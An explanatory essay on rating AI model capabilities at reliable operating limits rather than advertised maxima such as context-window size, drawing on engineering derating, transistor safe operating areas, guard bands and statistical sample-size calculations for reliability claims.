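# Rating AI Capabilities at Reliable Operating Limits

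## Nominal maxima and reliable limits

Developers usually describe AI systems by their largest figures, such as the longest input a model accepts, its best test score, or the longest job it has finished. Engineers who specify motors or transistors also use ratings. A rating is the value up to which a product works reliably under stated conditions. Rating an AI capability means finding that value for a model.

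Suppose a lawyer loads 900,000 tokens of supply contracts into a language model with a one-million-token context window (room for roughly a million short pieces of text) and asks which clauses let a supplier raise prices without notice. The advertised window size shows only whether the model will accept the input. It doesn't show whether the model can sometimes answer correctly or how often it will, though it is easy to assume it does.

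### Accepting an input

A token is the unit of text a language model processes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, it can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. By this rough conversion, the lawyer's contracts run to about 675,000 words. The same document produces different token counts in different models, so two models with a one-million-token limit may not hold the same number of pages.

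The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one request. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the Claude models, lists what counts toward it: the instructions, the earlier conversation, attached documents, tool descriptions, and everything the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a million-token window and can write up to 128,000 tokens per request, but a 900,000-token input leaves room for only 100,000. If the lawyer's software requests the full 128,000 anyway, Anthropic's servers accept the request and cut the answer off if the window fills. If the input alone exceeds the window, they return an error.

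Other software shortens the input instead of returning an error, which would at least be clear. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, warns that a system may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, and that silently dropping text can remove the first definition in a document. The lawyer would then get a normal-looking reply, with no sign that the model hadn't received some of the contracts.

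Raschka also distinguishes the longest input a model's software accepts from the lengths of text used in training. An engineer can raise the accepted maximum by changing a setting or by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position. The model will then run on longer inputs, but it may be poor at finding and combining information beyond the lengths it learned to handle. Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

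A nominal maximum is the largest value a system accepts or has reached, stated without a reliability level. A context window is one example. A record score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking them) is another, if the developer picked the best of many settings and does not say how often the result recurs.

Electrical engineers have separate terms for the different uses of such a number. Their standards body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines these terms in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. Electropedia's *nominal value* (2001) defines a nominal value as one that identifies a device, generally a round number. Electropedia's *limiting value* (2001) defines a limiting value as the greatest or smallest value that a specification allows. "One million tokens" is used in both ways, to place the model in a product class and to mark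 roughly where the servers stop taking text. Neither definition covers how well the device works at that value. A rated value comes closer, because Electropedia's *rated value* (2001) ties it to a specified set of operating conditions.

Measurement scientists make a similar distinction for instruments. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *rated operating conditions* as those an instrument needs to perform as designed. A *limiting operating condition* is an extreme that the instrument must withstand without damage. A laboratory balance might survive a night in a van at 45 °C but weigh accurately only between 15 °C and 30 °C. Similarly, a model with 900,000 tokens in its context window may still run but not give reliable answers.

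### Answering correctly once, and answering correctly often

To find out how well the model reads the contracts, an evaluator gives it test items with known answers and runs several trials, or attempts, on each. One trial is not enough, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. There is a setting, temperature, that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Even at zero some variation remains, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, for instance because of how a provider groups requests together for processing. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

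One correct answer therefore shows that the model can do the task, but not how often it will succeed. Engineers describe this in terms of reliability, which Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under given conditions. For a language model, it makes more sense to count requests or tasks than hours. A rating's reliability level is the success rate it specifies, such as 80% or 99%.

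A more capable system is not always more reliable. Researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that a system with a 70% success rate on a task does not do that task reliably, since it may fail on any given attempt. They add that a less capable system can be highly reliable inside its operating envelope, meaning the range of work it suits. A modest model that reads short contracts almost perfectly may be more useful to a lawyer than a stronger one working near the limit of its context window.

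The Princeton researchers write about AI agents, which are systems that work in a loop toward a goal, choosing their own next step and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that makes the agent run and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from. The broader sense of "harness" suits ratings better because a change to any of this software can change the success rate.

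Anthropic also describes how developers use a set of test tasks differently as agents improve. While an agent fails most of the tasks, developers use them to see whether it can do the work at all. Once it passes nearly all of them, developers keep running them to check that it still does the work reliably.

### The four parts of an effective limit

An effective limit is the largest value at which performance still meets a stated threshold under stated conditions. For the lawyer's model, one such limit might read:

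> Given up to 50,000 tokens of English-language supply contracts, the model lists every clause that allows a price rise without notice, and no other clause, in at least 95% of requests. This rate is for a single attempt at default settings, without a search tool.

The statement has four parts. The quantity is input length, with a value of 50,000 tokens. The threshold, which an answer must meet to count as a success, is every relevant clause and no others. The reliability level is 95%. The rating conditions are the circumstances of the measurement: English, supply contracts, default settings, one attempt and no search tool.

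The sentence needs all of its parts to be useful. Without the threshold, a reply that finds four clauses out of five might pass. Without the reliability level, "up to 50,000 tokens" is just a smaller nominal maximum. Without the conditions, nobody can repeat the test, and a user with German contracts can't tell that the figure doesn't cover them. Some tests report only an average score at each input length, so a single cut-off on that average has to serve as both the threshold and the reliability level. Benchmarks of long-input performance set this cut-off at different levels.

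The phrase "rating conditions" comes from product engineering. A heat pump's output depends on the temperatures around it, so a figure for heating capacity means little unless everyone measures it the same way. IEQ-GA's glossary entry *rating conditions* repeats the definition in the European standard EN 14511, which describes them as standardized conditions for determining data such as heating capacity and power input.

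For language models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record conditions such as how much reasoning the model could do before answering, whether its safeguards were on, and how the scoring combined several attempts. The record should also name the company that runs the model, because different providers may serve nominally the same model with different context lengths, or with its internal numbers stored at lower precision. These differences can change how the model behaves, so a limit measured on one provider's servers may not hold on another's.

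A rating should also state its confidence level, which is how often the procedure behind the rating would give a bound that holds. This number describes the evidence rather than the model. The usual choice is 95%. *What are confidence intervals?*, from the US measurement institute NIST, explains that if someone sampled the same population many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

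The confidence level is easy to confuse with the reliability level, especially when both are 95%. Suppose the lawyer tries 20 contracts and the model gets all 20 right. A model with a true success rate of 90% would do that about 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). So 20 successes out of 20 do not support a promise of even 90% reliability at 95% confidence.

### One model, several limits

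The following success rates for the lawyer's model on two tasks are invented. In this example, each rate comes from enough trials to make sampling error negligible, and the settings never change.

| Input length (tokens) | Finds one named clause | Finds every clause allowing a price rise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 200,000 | 97% | 82% |
| 400,000 | 95% | 68% |
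| 900,000 | 88% | 41% |

This model's effective context length, meaning its effective limit for input length, depends on the task and the reliability level. For finding one named clause, it is 100,000 tokens at 99% reliability, 400,000 at 95%, and at least 900,000 at 80%. For finding every relevant clause, it is 50,000 tokens at 95% and 200,000 at 80%, and no length in the table qualifies at 99%. The largest of these limits is at least 18 times the smallest.

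The choice among them depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone looking for a half-remembered clause can check the reply in a minute, so 80% may be enough, but someone certifying to a client that no other such clause exists needs a higher rate. A seller could also use the freedom to choose to make a product look better, printing "900,000 tokens" based on the easier task and the lower rate. If the rating states all four parts, readers can at least see that choice.

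The table gives rates only for the lengths in its rows, so at 95% it supports a limit of 400,000 tokens for the single clause, but not 500,000. A limit is safe to use only if every shorter length in the table also passes. If the model had dropped to 90% at 100,000 tokens and recovered at 200,000, the limit at 95% would be 50,000. After finding the limit, an engineer might stay further below it to gain a margin, a practice known as derating.

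The lawyer's request is in the bottom right corner. At 900,000 tokens, the model finds every clause 41% of the time, so it can do the task but usually fails. If failures were independent, five attempts would include at least one fully correct answer about 93% of the time. That helps only a user who can recognize the correct answer, and a lawyer who could do that would have little need for the model.

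### What a buyer, an engineer and a regulator need

A buyer comparing a one-million-token model with a 400,000-token model cannot tell from those numbers which one reads contracts better. Test reports can help, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among their users. The buyer also has to decide how much human checking to pay for. The Princeton researchers note that 90% accuracy may be fine for a tool that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone, so a buyer cannot judge a reliability level without knowing who will check the output.

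An engineer who builds on the model has to design around its reliable limit. Raschka advises starting from the lengths of real requests rather than the advertised maximum, and measuring quality at several lengths. Using the invented table, an engineer might split the 900,000 tokens into 18 batches of 50,000, each with a 96% chance of a complete answer. If the batches fail independently, all 18 will be right only about 48% of the time, little better than the 41% for the single large request. For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, each batch would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Splitting also fails if a clause in one batch depends on a definition in another. A rating for one request therefore does not carry over to a job made of many, and an engineer who works only from the context window has no reason to make this calculation.

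A regulator may need both nominal maxima and reliable limits. Before an aircraft system enters service, it has to meet reliability targets that depend on how bad a failure would be, and the Princeton researchers suggest that reliability thresholds could similarly inform decisions about deploying AI. A nominal maximum can't show whether a model meets such a threshold. But when the worry is misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, the regulator needs to know the most a model can do under favorable conditions, since an attacker can try again after every failure. A 2% success rate on such a task would be a serious finding, and a rating at the 95% level would leave it out.

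## How engineers derate components and chart safe operating areas

Electronic engineers routinely derate parts, which means they design circuits to keep each part some way below the limits in its maker's datasheet. For example, a capacitor rated for 100 V might get only 60 V in a satellite. Power transistors fail from combinations of stresses, so their makers also publish a chart of safe combinations.

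### The two tables in a datasheet

A chip's datasheet usually has one table of absolute maximum ratings, which are stresses the part may survive, and another of recommended operating conditions, under which the maker specifies that the part will work.

A component's absolute maximum rating can be far above its recommended operating range. For one family of programmable chips, AMD's *Absolute Maximum Ratings* (2026) gives 0.970 V as the upper limit for the main logic supply, while AMD's *Recommended Operating Conditions* (2026) gives a range of 0.676 V to 0.724 V for the same supply in the low-voltage version. At 0.85 V the low-voltage chip may well survive, but AMD does not promise that it will compute correctly. AMD also warns that long exposure to absolute maximum conditions may affect reliability.

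Engineers sometimes ask whether they can exceed just one of these ratings by a little. The answer is no, according to Ardizzoni, in *What's the big deal about ABSOLUTE MAXIMUM RATINGS?*, a column for customers of the chip maker Analog Devices. Most other figures in a datasheet are "typical" values, which a new design can reproduce if it keeps to the recommended conditions. The maker guarantees only the stated minimums and maximums, on the strength of the design or of extensive testing. (How many parts it has to test is a statistical question, which comes up again with tolerances.)

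Analog Devices' *Observing Maximum Ratings or How to Avoid Forecasts of Doom* explains that an absolute maximum rating includes no safety margin. Some parts tolerate much more than their rating and others only slightly more, and makers never state which. Too much voltage can permanently break down the thin oxide layer that insulates part of a transistor.

Some of these limits also depend on the state of the rest of the circuit. For example, an amplifier's input may have to stay between 0.3 V below its lower supply voltage and 0.3 V above its upper one. With a 10 V supply running, an input of 8 V is within the limit. Before the supply comes on, the same input is far over the limit and can open unintended current paths that short-circuit the supply and destroy the chip.

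### How temperature limits power

A working chip turns electrical power into heat. The temperature that matters most for its survival is the junction temperature, measured or estimated inside the semiconductor itself. Texas Instruments' *Semiconductor and IC Package Thermal Metrics* (2003) gives the junction temperature as the temperature of the surrounding air plus the power multiplied by a thermal resistance. Rearranged, the formula gives the most power a part can handle:

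P = (Tj,max − Ta) / Rθ

Here Tj,max is the highest permitted junction temperature, Ta is the air temperature, and Rθ is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees the junction warms per watt.

Suppose a part has a maximum junction temperature of 150 °C and a thermal resistance of 50 °C per watt. In air at 25 °C, it can handle (150 − 25) / 50 = 2.5 W. At 85 °C, which is possible inside a sealed box of electronics, it can handle (150 − 85) / 50 = 1.3 W. Each extra degree of air temperature lowers the limit by 0.02 W, until it reaches zero at 150 °C. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this as a 2.5 W part, but an engineer designing for the hot box would have to work with about half that.

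Both results allow the junction to reach its absolute maximum temperature. NASA sets a lower junction limit of 110 °C for semiconductor devices such as transistors. At 85 °C, that limit allows (110 − 85) / 50 = 0.5 W, a fifth of the 2.5 W figure.

The thermal resistance is also rated under specific conditions. Texas Instruments describes it as the most often misused thermal figure, because it applies to a chip mounted on a specific test board. By the company's rule of thumb, circuit board design affects it most, ahead of chip size, and even altitude has a noticeable effect. If a cramped board raised the thermal resistance in the example to 100 °C per watt, the safe power at 85 °C would fall from 0.5 W to 0.25 W. An engineer who relied on the datasheet value would then run the junction at 135 °C instead of the expected 110 °C.

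### Derating rules for spacecraft and ships

NASA's 110 °C limit comes from NASA's *EEE Parts Derating*, a short guide to electrical, electronic and electromechanical parts. It gives these typical factors:

| Part | Maximum in use |
|---|---|
| Capacitors | 60% of rated voltage |
| Resistors | 60% of rated power |
| Semiconductor devices | 50% of rated power, 75% of rated voltage, 110 °C at the junction |
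| Microcircuits | 75% of rated power, 80% of rated supply voltage, 100 °C at the junction |
| Relays and connectors | 50% of rated current |

A semiconductor has to meet all of its limits at once, and which one is strictest depends on the surroundings. If the part in the example has a rated power of 2.5 W, the 50% rule allows 1.25 W. In air at 25 °C, that is stricter than the junction rule, which would allow 1.7 W. At 85 °C, the junction rule is stricter and allows only 0.5 W. The two rules allow the same power at 47.5 °C.

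These fixed factors save designers from calculating how much stress each part can take. In the longer method NASA describes, the designer starts from a required reliability and uses a military handbook of failure-rate models to find the allowable stress. A fixed factor is not tied to a specific reliability level, so a designer who runs a capacitor at 60% of its rated voltage knows that it will fail less often but does not know its failure rate.

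European space agencies and companies share a set of standards called ECSS. One of them, *Derating* (2021), defines a load ratio as the operating level allowed after derating, given as a percentage of the rating. For an ordinary bipolar transistor, the load ratio is 75% for voltage and current and 65% for power. The junction temperature limit is 110 °C or 40 °C below the manufacturer's maximum, whichever is lower. A transistor with a maximum of 125 °C therefore has a limit of 85 °C and could handle no power in air at that temperature.

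ECSS relaxes the junction limit to 125 °C for parts with a maximum of at least 150 °C, if the maker can supply evaluation reports that cover the length of the mission. An engineer with better evidence can therefore use more of the part's capacity.

The US Navy's derating rules depend on where the equipment will operate. For a common type of digital chip in a sealed package, NAVSEA's *Microcircuit Derating* (2014) limits the junction temperature to 125 °C in a protected environment, 110 °C in a normal one and 100 °C in a severe one. For the same type of chip in plastic with no built-in path for heat, it allows 70 °C in a protected environment and lists no values for the other two.

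### Why lower stress gives longer life

ECSS explains derating with two overlapping curves, one showing how strength varies among parts of the same type and the other showing how the stress on them varies. Failures occur where the curves overlap, because a weak part may be under high stress there. Derating moves the stress curve away from the strength curve and shrinks the overlap.

A hypothetical example shows how much derating can reduce failures. Suppose a type of capacitor breaks down at 100 V on average, with a standard deviation of 10 V, and the circuit applies 80 V on average, with a standard deviation of 5 V. If both voltages are normally distributed and independent, the applied voltage exceeds the breakdown voltage in about 1 case in 27. If the designer lowers the average applied voltage to 60 V, the rate falls to about 1 in 5,800.

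Heat also wears parts out over time. Many of the processes involved are chemical or physical reactions that speed up with temperature, and engineers describe them with the Arrhenius relation. It makes the rate of a process proportional to exp(−Ea / kT), where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Ea is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the process is to temperature. If one process causes the failures, a part at a cooler temperature T1 will outlast the same part at a hotter temperature T2 by a factor of

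exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T1 − 1/T2)]

For an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, NAVSEA's rule is that every 10 °C increase in junction temperature roughly halves a chip's life. This is about right near room temperature, where the formula gives a factor of 1.9 between 25 °C and 35 °C. The rule overstates the effect in hot chips, since the factor between 110 °C and 120 °C is only 1.5. Lowering a junction from 150 °C to 110 °C makes it last about four times as long by the formula, compared with sixteen times by the rule.

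The activation energy matters even more when engineers use a short, hot test to predict years of cooler operation. Suppose a memory chip lasts 1,000 hours at 125 °C. That corresponds to about 4.8 years at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.6 electronvolts, but only about 2.6 years if it is 0.5. ECSS tells engineers to use 0.6 or lower for memory chips that hold data without power, which keeps them from overestimating how long the chips will last.

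### When derating goes too far

Derating adds expense and weight. If a capacitor may run at only 60% of its rated voltage, engineers must choose one with a higher rating, which will usually be larger. ECSS warns that too much derating leads to oversized components, which add excess volume and weight. It therefore tries, where possible, to set limits that account for mission length and how hot the parts run.

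Engineers can also easily derate twice by accident. If a parts engineer allows 60% of a rating, and a circuit designer mistakes that figure for the full rating and takes 60% of it, the part is limited to 36% of its original rating. NAVSEA tells designers to derate only enough to improve reliability, and only once.

Too little stress can also make a component less reliable. A relay is a switch with metal contacts, and a very small current may not break through the film that forms on them. ECSS therefore sets a minimum current as well as a maximum. A relay with contacts rated above 5 A must carry more than 10% of its rated contact current.

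### The safe operating area of a power transistor

A power MOSFET is a transistor that switches or controls large currents. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines how easily current flows between the other two. The transistor produces little heat when it is fully on, because the voltage across it is low, or when it is off, because almost no current flows through it. In between, it can have a high voltage across it and a large current through it at the same time, and it produces heat at a rate equal to the product of the two.

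A transistor may tolerate 20 V and 100 A separately but not together, so its datasheet includes a chart of the safe operating area, which is the range of voltage and current combinations it can withstand without damage. The horizontal axis shows the voltage across the transistor and the vertical axis shows the current through it, both on logarithmic scales. *Linear Mode Operation and Safe Operating Diagram of Power-MOSFETs* (Schoiswohl, 2017) derives the chart's five boundaries for a 25 V Infineon transistor.

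The leftmost line on the chart, which slopes upward, is the on-resistance boundary. Even a fully switched-on transistor has some resistance, so a small voltage can drive only a limited current through it.

The line then meets the current boundary, a horizontal limit set by how much current the package's wires or metal clip can carry between the chip and the external circuit.

Next, the boundary slopes downward along the line of maximum power. Engineers calculate this maximum as they do for thermal derating, by dividing the permitted temperature rise by a thermal resistance. Since power is voltage times current, doubling the voltage halves the safe current.

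The steeper part of the boundary, at higher voltages, is the thermal-instability boundary. In one of Schoiswohl's examples, it runs from 105 A at 8 V to 12 A at 25 V, so the power the transistor can safely handle falls from 840 W to 300 W. A simple heat calculation would give the same power limit at both voltages.

The chart ends on the right at a vertical line, the voltage boundary, where the transistor breaks down.

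Thermal instability starts when one spot on a chip runs slightly warmer than the rest, for example because the solder beneath it is uneven. Heat lets current start to flow at a lower gate voltage, which increases the current, but it also makes electrons less mobile, which reduces it. At high gate voltages the loss of mobility has the larger effect, so the warm spot draws less current and cools down. At low gate voltages the warm spot draws more current and gets hotter. If it generates heat faster than the heat can escape, it destroys the chip, even at an average temperature that would otherwise be safe.

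The boundaries for power and thermal instability depend on how long the stress lasts, because a chip takes time to heat up. A datasheet chart therefore has a separate line for each pulse length. Wallace's *Using MOSFET Safe Operating Area Curves in Your Design* works through an example of a Texas Instruments transistor with 12 V across it. The chart limits the current to 7.3 A for a 10-millisecond pulse and 4.1 A for a 100-millisecond pulse. Interpolating between the two gives a limit of 6.1 A for 20 milliseconds.

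All of these figures assume that the transistor's case is at 25 °C. For a hotter case, Wallace scales the current by the temperature rise that remains. With a maximum junction temperature of 150 °C and a case at 100 °C, only 50 of the original 125 degrees are left, so the safe current falls to 40% of its value on the chart. The last figure in this table applies the same scaling to the longest pulse:

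| Pulse length | Case at 25 °C | Case at 100 °C |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 ms | 7.3 A | 2.9 A |
| 20 ms | 6.1 A | 2.4 A |
| 100 ms | 4.1 A | 1.6 A |

Heat therefore shrinks the safe area by lowering the boundaries for power and thermal instability. The package's current limit stays where it is.

### How makers draw the chart

Engineers can calculate four of the five boundaries of a transistor's safe operating area from its other specifications. The fifth is thermal instability, and according to Brett Barr, a product marketing engineer at Texas Instruments, calculated lines for it tend to be far too high or far too low. Texas Instruments instead tests transistors to failure at a range of voltages and pulse lengths and draws a line through the failure points. It then lowers the line by 30–40%, depending on how much the parts vary.

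Other makers do this differently, and there is no industry standard. Barr has seen some publish the actual failure points as the limits of their guaranteed safe area, though Barr's employer sells competing parts, so Barr is not a neutral source. Two transistors could therefore have identical charts even though one has a margin of a third and the other has none, and an engineer could not tell them apart without the test data.

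The charts also assume a square pulse, in which voltage and current stay constant. In most real circuits the power rises or falls during the pulse, which stresses the component less. Wallace gives the example of a transistor carrying 6 A while the voltage across it falls steadily from 12 V to zero over 20 milliseconds. The total energy is the same as in a 10-millisecond square pulse at 12 V and 6 A, which is within the 7.3 A limit.

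A circuit can still leave the safe area unexpectedly. onsemi's *Understanding Power MOSFET Saturation Operation Capability* (2023) describes a transistor that survived a short circuit of about 12 microseconds, with a peak power of nearly 10 kW, but failed shortly afterward, when its gate voltage was already close to zero. A resistor of about 400 ohms had slowed the switch-off, keeping the transistor in the unstable region for too long. With a 10-ohm resistor, the transistor survived the same fault.

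### What derating depends on

Derating works when engineers know the stress on a part, know how that stress makes it fail, and can rely on untested parts to behave like the ones they tested. Derating a language model would require the same knowledge.

The stress is usually the easiest of these to determine, because an engineer can measure voltage, current and temperature in the finished circuit. ECSS asks for the derating analysis to be done at the highest temperature at which the equipment must pass its acceptance test, so that the margin covers the worst expected case.

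A component's failure mechanism can change without anyone noticing. According to onsemi, early safe operating charts for MOSFETs showed only the calculated power limit, which was good enough because the transistors of the time failed well above it. Later designs passed more current for a given change in gate voltage and failed below the calculated limit at higher voltages, so an engineer could have destroyed one while staying within the old chart. Manufacturers had to add measured data to the charts. A NASA report, *Power MOSFET Thermal Instability Operation Characterization Support*, traces the problem to designs from 1998 onward. Several manufacturers had moved the unstable region inside the supposedly safe area to get faster switching and lower resistance.

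A safe operating area may sometimes have no stable boundary. NASA slides on diodes hit by heavy ions, a hazard in space, show that earlier damage can change the voltage at which a later hit burns the diode out. Because testing alters the part, engineers cannot accurately identify a safe region.

The third requirement is that strength varies little from one part to the next. In the capacitor example, a stress of 60 V exceeded the strength in about 1 case in 5,800. If the standard deviation of the strength were 20 V instead of 10 V, with the same average, that would rise to about 1 in 38, so the same derating would give far less protection.

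Space agencies therefore work hard to make sure that parts are alike. *NASA Standards Update* (Douglas and Majewicz, 2024) describes four levels of assurance. At the strictest level, engineers screen the parts, test samples from each production lot, and cut some open to inspect the workmanship. At the loosest, they use commercial parts with no additional screening, and NASA considers detailed information about the manufacturer and the part's history essential if the application has little tolerance for risk.

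Where evidence is limited, the rules are more cautious or give no numbers. NAVSEA adjusts its limits for silicon semiconductors by quality level and length of service, but does not do so for individual gallium arsenide semiconductors because the technology is less mature. ECSS leaves out some component families for lack of experimental data and failure history, and refers engineers to a reliability specialist instead. It also forbids them from using derating to justify treating a part as if it had a higher quality level.

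## Tolerances and the number of tests behind a guaranteed value

Manufacturers cannot test every part under every condition. To guarantee a value, they have to learn how much their parts vary and test enough of them that good results are unlikely to be luck. The calculations that set the number of parts to test also show how many questions a language model must answer correctly before anyone can promise 95% or 99% reliability.

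### Minimum, typical and maximum values

A datasheet may list up to three values for the same property. For example, a chip might draw a typical current of 1.0 mA and a maximum of 1.5 mA. The typical value describes an ordinary chip at room temperature, and if a designer chooses a battery based on it, some devices will go flat early. The maximum is a limit that every chip should meet across the stated range of temperatures and voltages. A minimum is the equivalent limit for properties where too low a value is the problem, such as the output of a power supply.

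Microchip's *Disclaimer*, a page from a chip datasheet, gives typical values at 25 °C and 3.0 V and tells customers to expect parts to vary around them.

Manufacturers don't necessarily test each part at the extremes of its operating range. Texas Instruments tests every unit of one voltage regulator against its limits at 25 °C, but relies on statistical correlation for the rest of the range from −40 °C to 125 °C, according to the datasheet a customer quotes in *LMR33630 method of defining electrical characteristics*, a thread on the company's support forum.

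If a datasheet leaves a minimum or maximum blank, the manufacturer does not guarantee that limit. In *LP38692-ADJ VIH and VIL values for EN pin*, another customer asked for some missing values, and the company's representative declined because supplying them would mean redefining the product.

A value labeled "maximum" is not always guaranteed either. Microchip also publishes graphs in which "maximum" means the average plus three standard deviations, based on a limited number of samples. Microchip neither tests nor guarantees that value, and about 1 in 740 parts would exceed it if the property were normally distributed.

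A language model's benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it is closest to a typical value. A buyer who reads it as a minimum makes the same mistake as the designer with the battery.

### Guard bands

Measuring instruments have errors too, so a part that measures just inside its limit may be outside it. Makers and calibration laboratories therefore set the test limit inside the specified limit, a practice called guard-banding. In an example from a manual by Fluke, which makes calibration equipment, one of its instruments is allowed an error of up to 350 nA when it supplies 1 mA. The laboratory's measurement uncertainty is 55 nA, so the laboratory passes the instrument only if the measured error is within 295 nA.

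*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how wide to make a guard band, the margin between the tolerance limit and the stricter limit used to accept parts. Without a guard band, a part that measures exactly at the tolerance limit has about a 50% chance of being outside it. If measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation u, a guard band of 2u reduces that chance to at most 2.3% for any part that passes.

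With a guard band, the maker rejects some good parts. In one of the guide's examples, a diode has to break down at −5.40 V or lower. It measures −5.47 V, with u equal to 0.05 V, so it has a 92% chance of meeting the specification. A 2u guard band would move the test limit to −5.50 V, so the maker would still reject the diode.

A guard band can also protect against wrongly deciding that someone has broken a limit. In the guide's example, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a 100 km/h limit before they issue a ticket. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

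### Strength values for aircraft parts

Measuring the breaking strength of a wing fitting destroys it, so engineers break specimens of the same material and infer a strength that nearly all of the material will meet or exceed.

US rules for large airplanes define "nearly all" according to what happens if a part breaks. *Material strength properties and material design values*, section 25.613 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers two cases. If a single member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the material must have the design strength with 99% probability, at 95% confidence. For redundant structures, where other members would safely take over the load, the requirement is 90% probability at 95% confidence.

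These levels developed from older handbook values. Before 1990, manufacturers had to use the "A" or "B" strengths in military handbooks unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved something else. A 1990 amendment replaced those strengths with stated probabilities and confidence levels, which also apply to non-metals, according to the FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003).

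The current handbook for metals, Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), defines two statistical bounds, T99 and T90. T99 is a 95% lower confidence limit on the 1st percentile of strength, and T90 is the same limit on the 10th percentile. A B-basis value is T90. An A-basis value is the lower of T99 and the minimum strength in the material's purchasing specification.

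If strength is normally distributed, engineers can calculate either bound as

x̄ − ks

where x̄ is the average strength of the specimens, s is their standard deviation, and k depends on the number of specimens, the probability and the confidence level. A small sample may by chance have too high an average or too little spread, and k is large enough to cover such bad luck 95% of the time. For ten specimens, the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a k of 3.981 for 99% probability and 2.355 for 90%.

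Suppose ten specimens of an alloy have an average strength of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa. The 99% bound is 500 − 3.981 × 10, or about 460 MPa. The table shows the bounds for other numbers of specimens with the same average and standard deviation.

| Specimens | k for 99% | 99% bound | k for 90% | 90% bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5.741 | 443 MPa | 3.407 | 466 MPa |
| 10 | 3.981 | 460 MPa | 2.355 | 476 MPa |
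| 100 | 2.68 | 473 MPa | 1.53 | 485 MPa |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 477 MPa | 1.28 | 487 MPa |

The alloy is equally strong in every row, but testing five specimens instead of 100 lowers the strength the engineer can use by 30 MPa because the evidence is weaker.

The regulation also requires engineers to consider heat, moisture and other conditions where they matter. It allows a higher design value if someone tests a specimen from each item before use. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be checking each answer before relying on it.

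### How many successes in a row

A strength test produces a number for each specimen, so even ten specimens show something about how much strength varies. When the lawyer from the earlier example checks whether a model found every relevant clause, the result is only a pass or a fail. A pass doesn't show how close the model came to failing, so the evaluator needs many more trials.

If the true success rate is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R at confidence level C, the evaluator needs enough trials that a model at exactly R would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

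Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9), or 28.4, so the evaluator needs 29 successes and no failures. The lawyer who tried 20 contracts would have needed nine more. For 99% reliability, the evaluator needs 299 successes, and for 99.9%, 2,995. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials, which is one reason 99% success rates are hard to establish for tasks that take hours.

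The same formula gives a strength bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution. With 299 specimens, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the population is at least as strong as the weakest one. National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) uses this method for 50 measurements that have to stay below a limit, so the bound is the largest measurement. The formula x̄ − ks can give a bound from ten specimens because it assumes the shape of the distribution's tail, but ten specimens provide very little evidence about that shape.

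An evaluator can allow for failures by planning a longer test. This table gives the number of trials required at 95% confidence:

| Reliability level | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

For a fixed number of trials, each failure lowers the bound. One failure in 29 trials lowers it from 90.2% to 84.7%. In 299 trials, the first failure lowers it from 99.0% to 98.4% and the second to 97.9%.

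The evaluator has to choose the column before testing. Suppose an evaluator plans 29 trials but adds 17 more, for a total of 46, if one of the first 29 fails. A model with a true success rate of exactly 90% would pass this two-stage test about 7.2% of the time, so the real confidence level is below 93%.

In longer tests, the required score includes a margin above the claimed reliability, much like a guard band. For example, to support a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence with 500 trials, a model can fail no more than 16, so it must score at least 96.8%.

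### Error bars on benchmark scores

AI evaluators who report uncertainty usually take a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. For a success rate p on N questions, they calculate a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N) and draw error bars 1.96 standard errors above and below p.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that standard errors based on the central limit theorem work badly for small benchmarks. If a model gets every question right, the standard error is zero. The lawyer's 20 successes out of 20 would count as 100% with no uncertainty, although the zero-failure formula supports a claim of only 86%.

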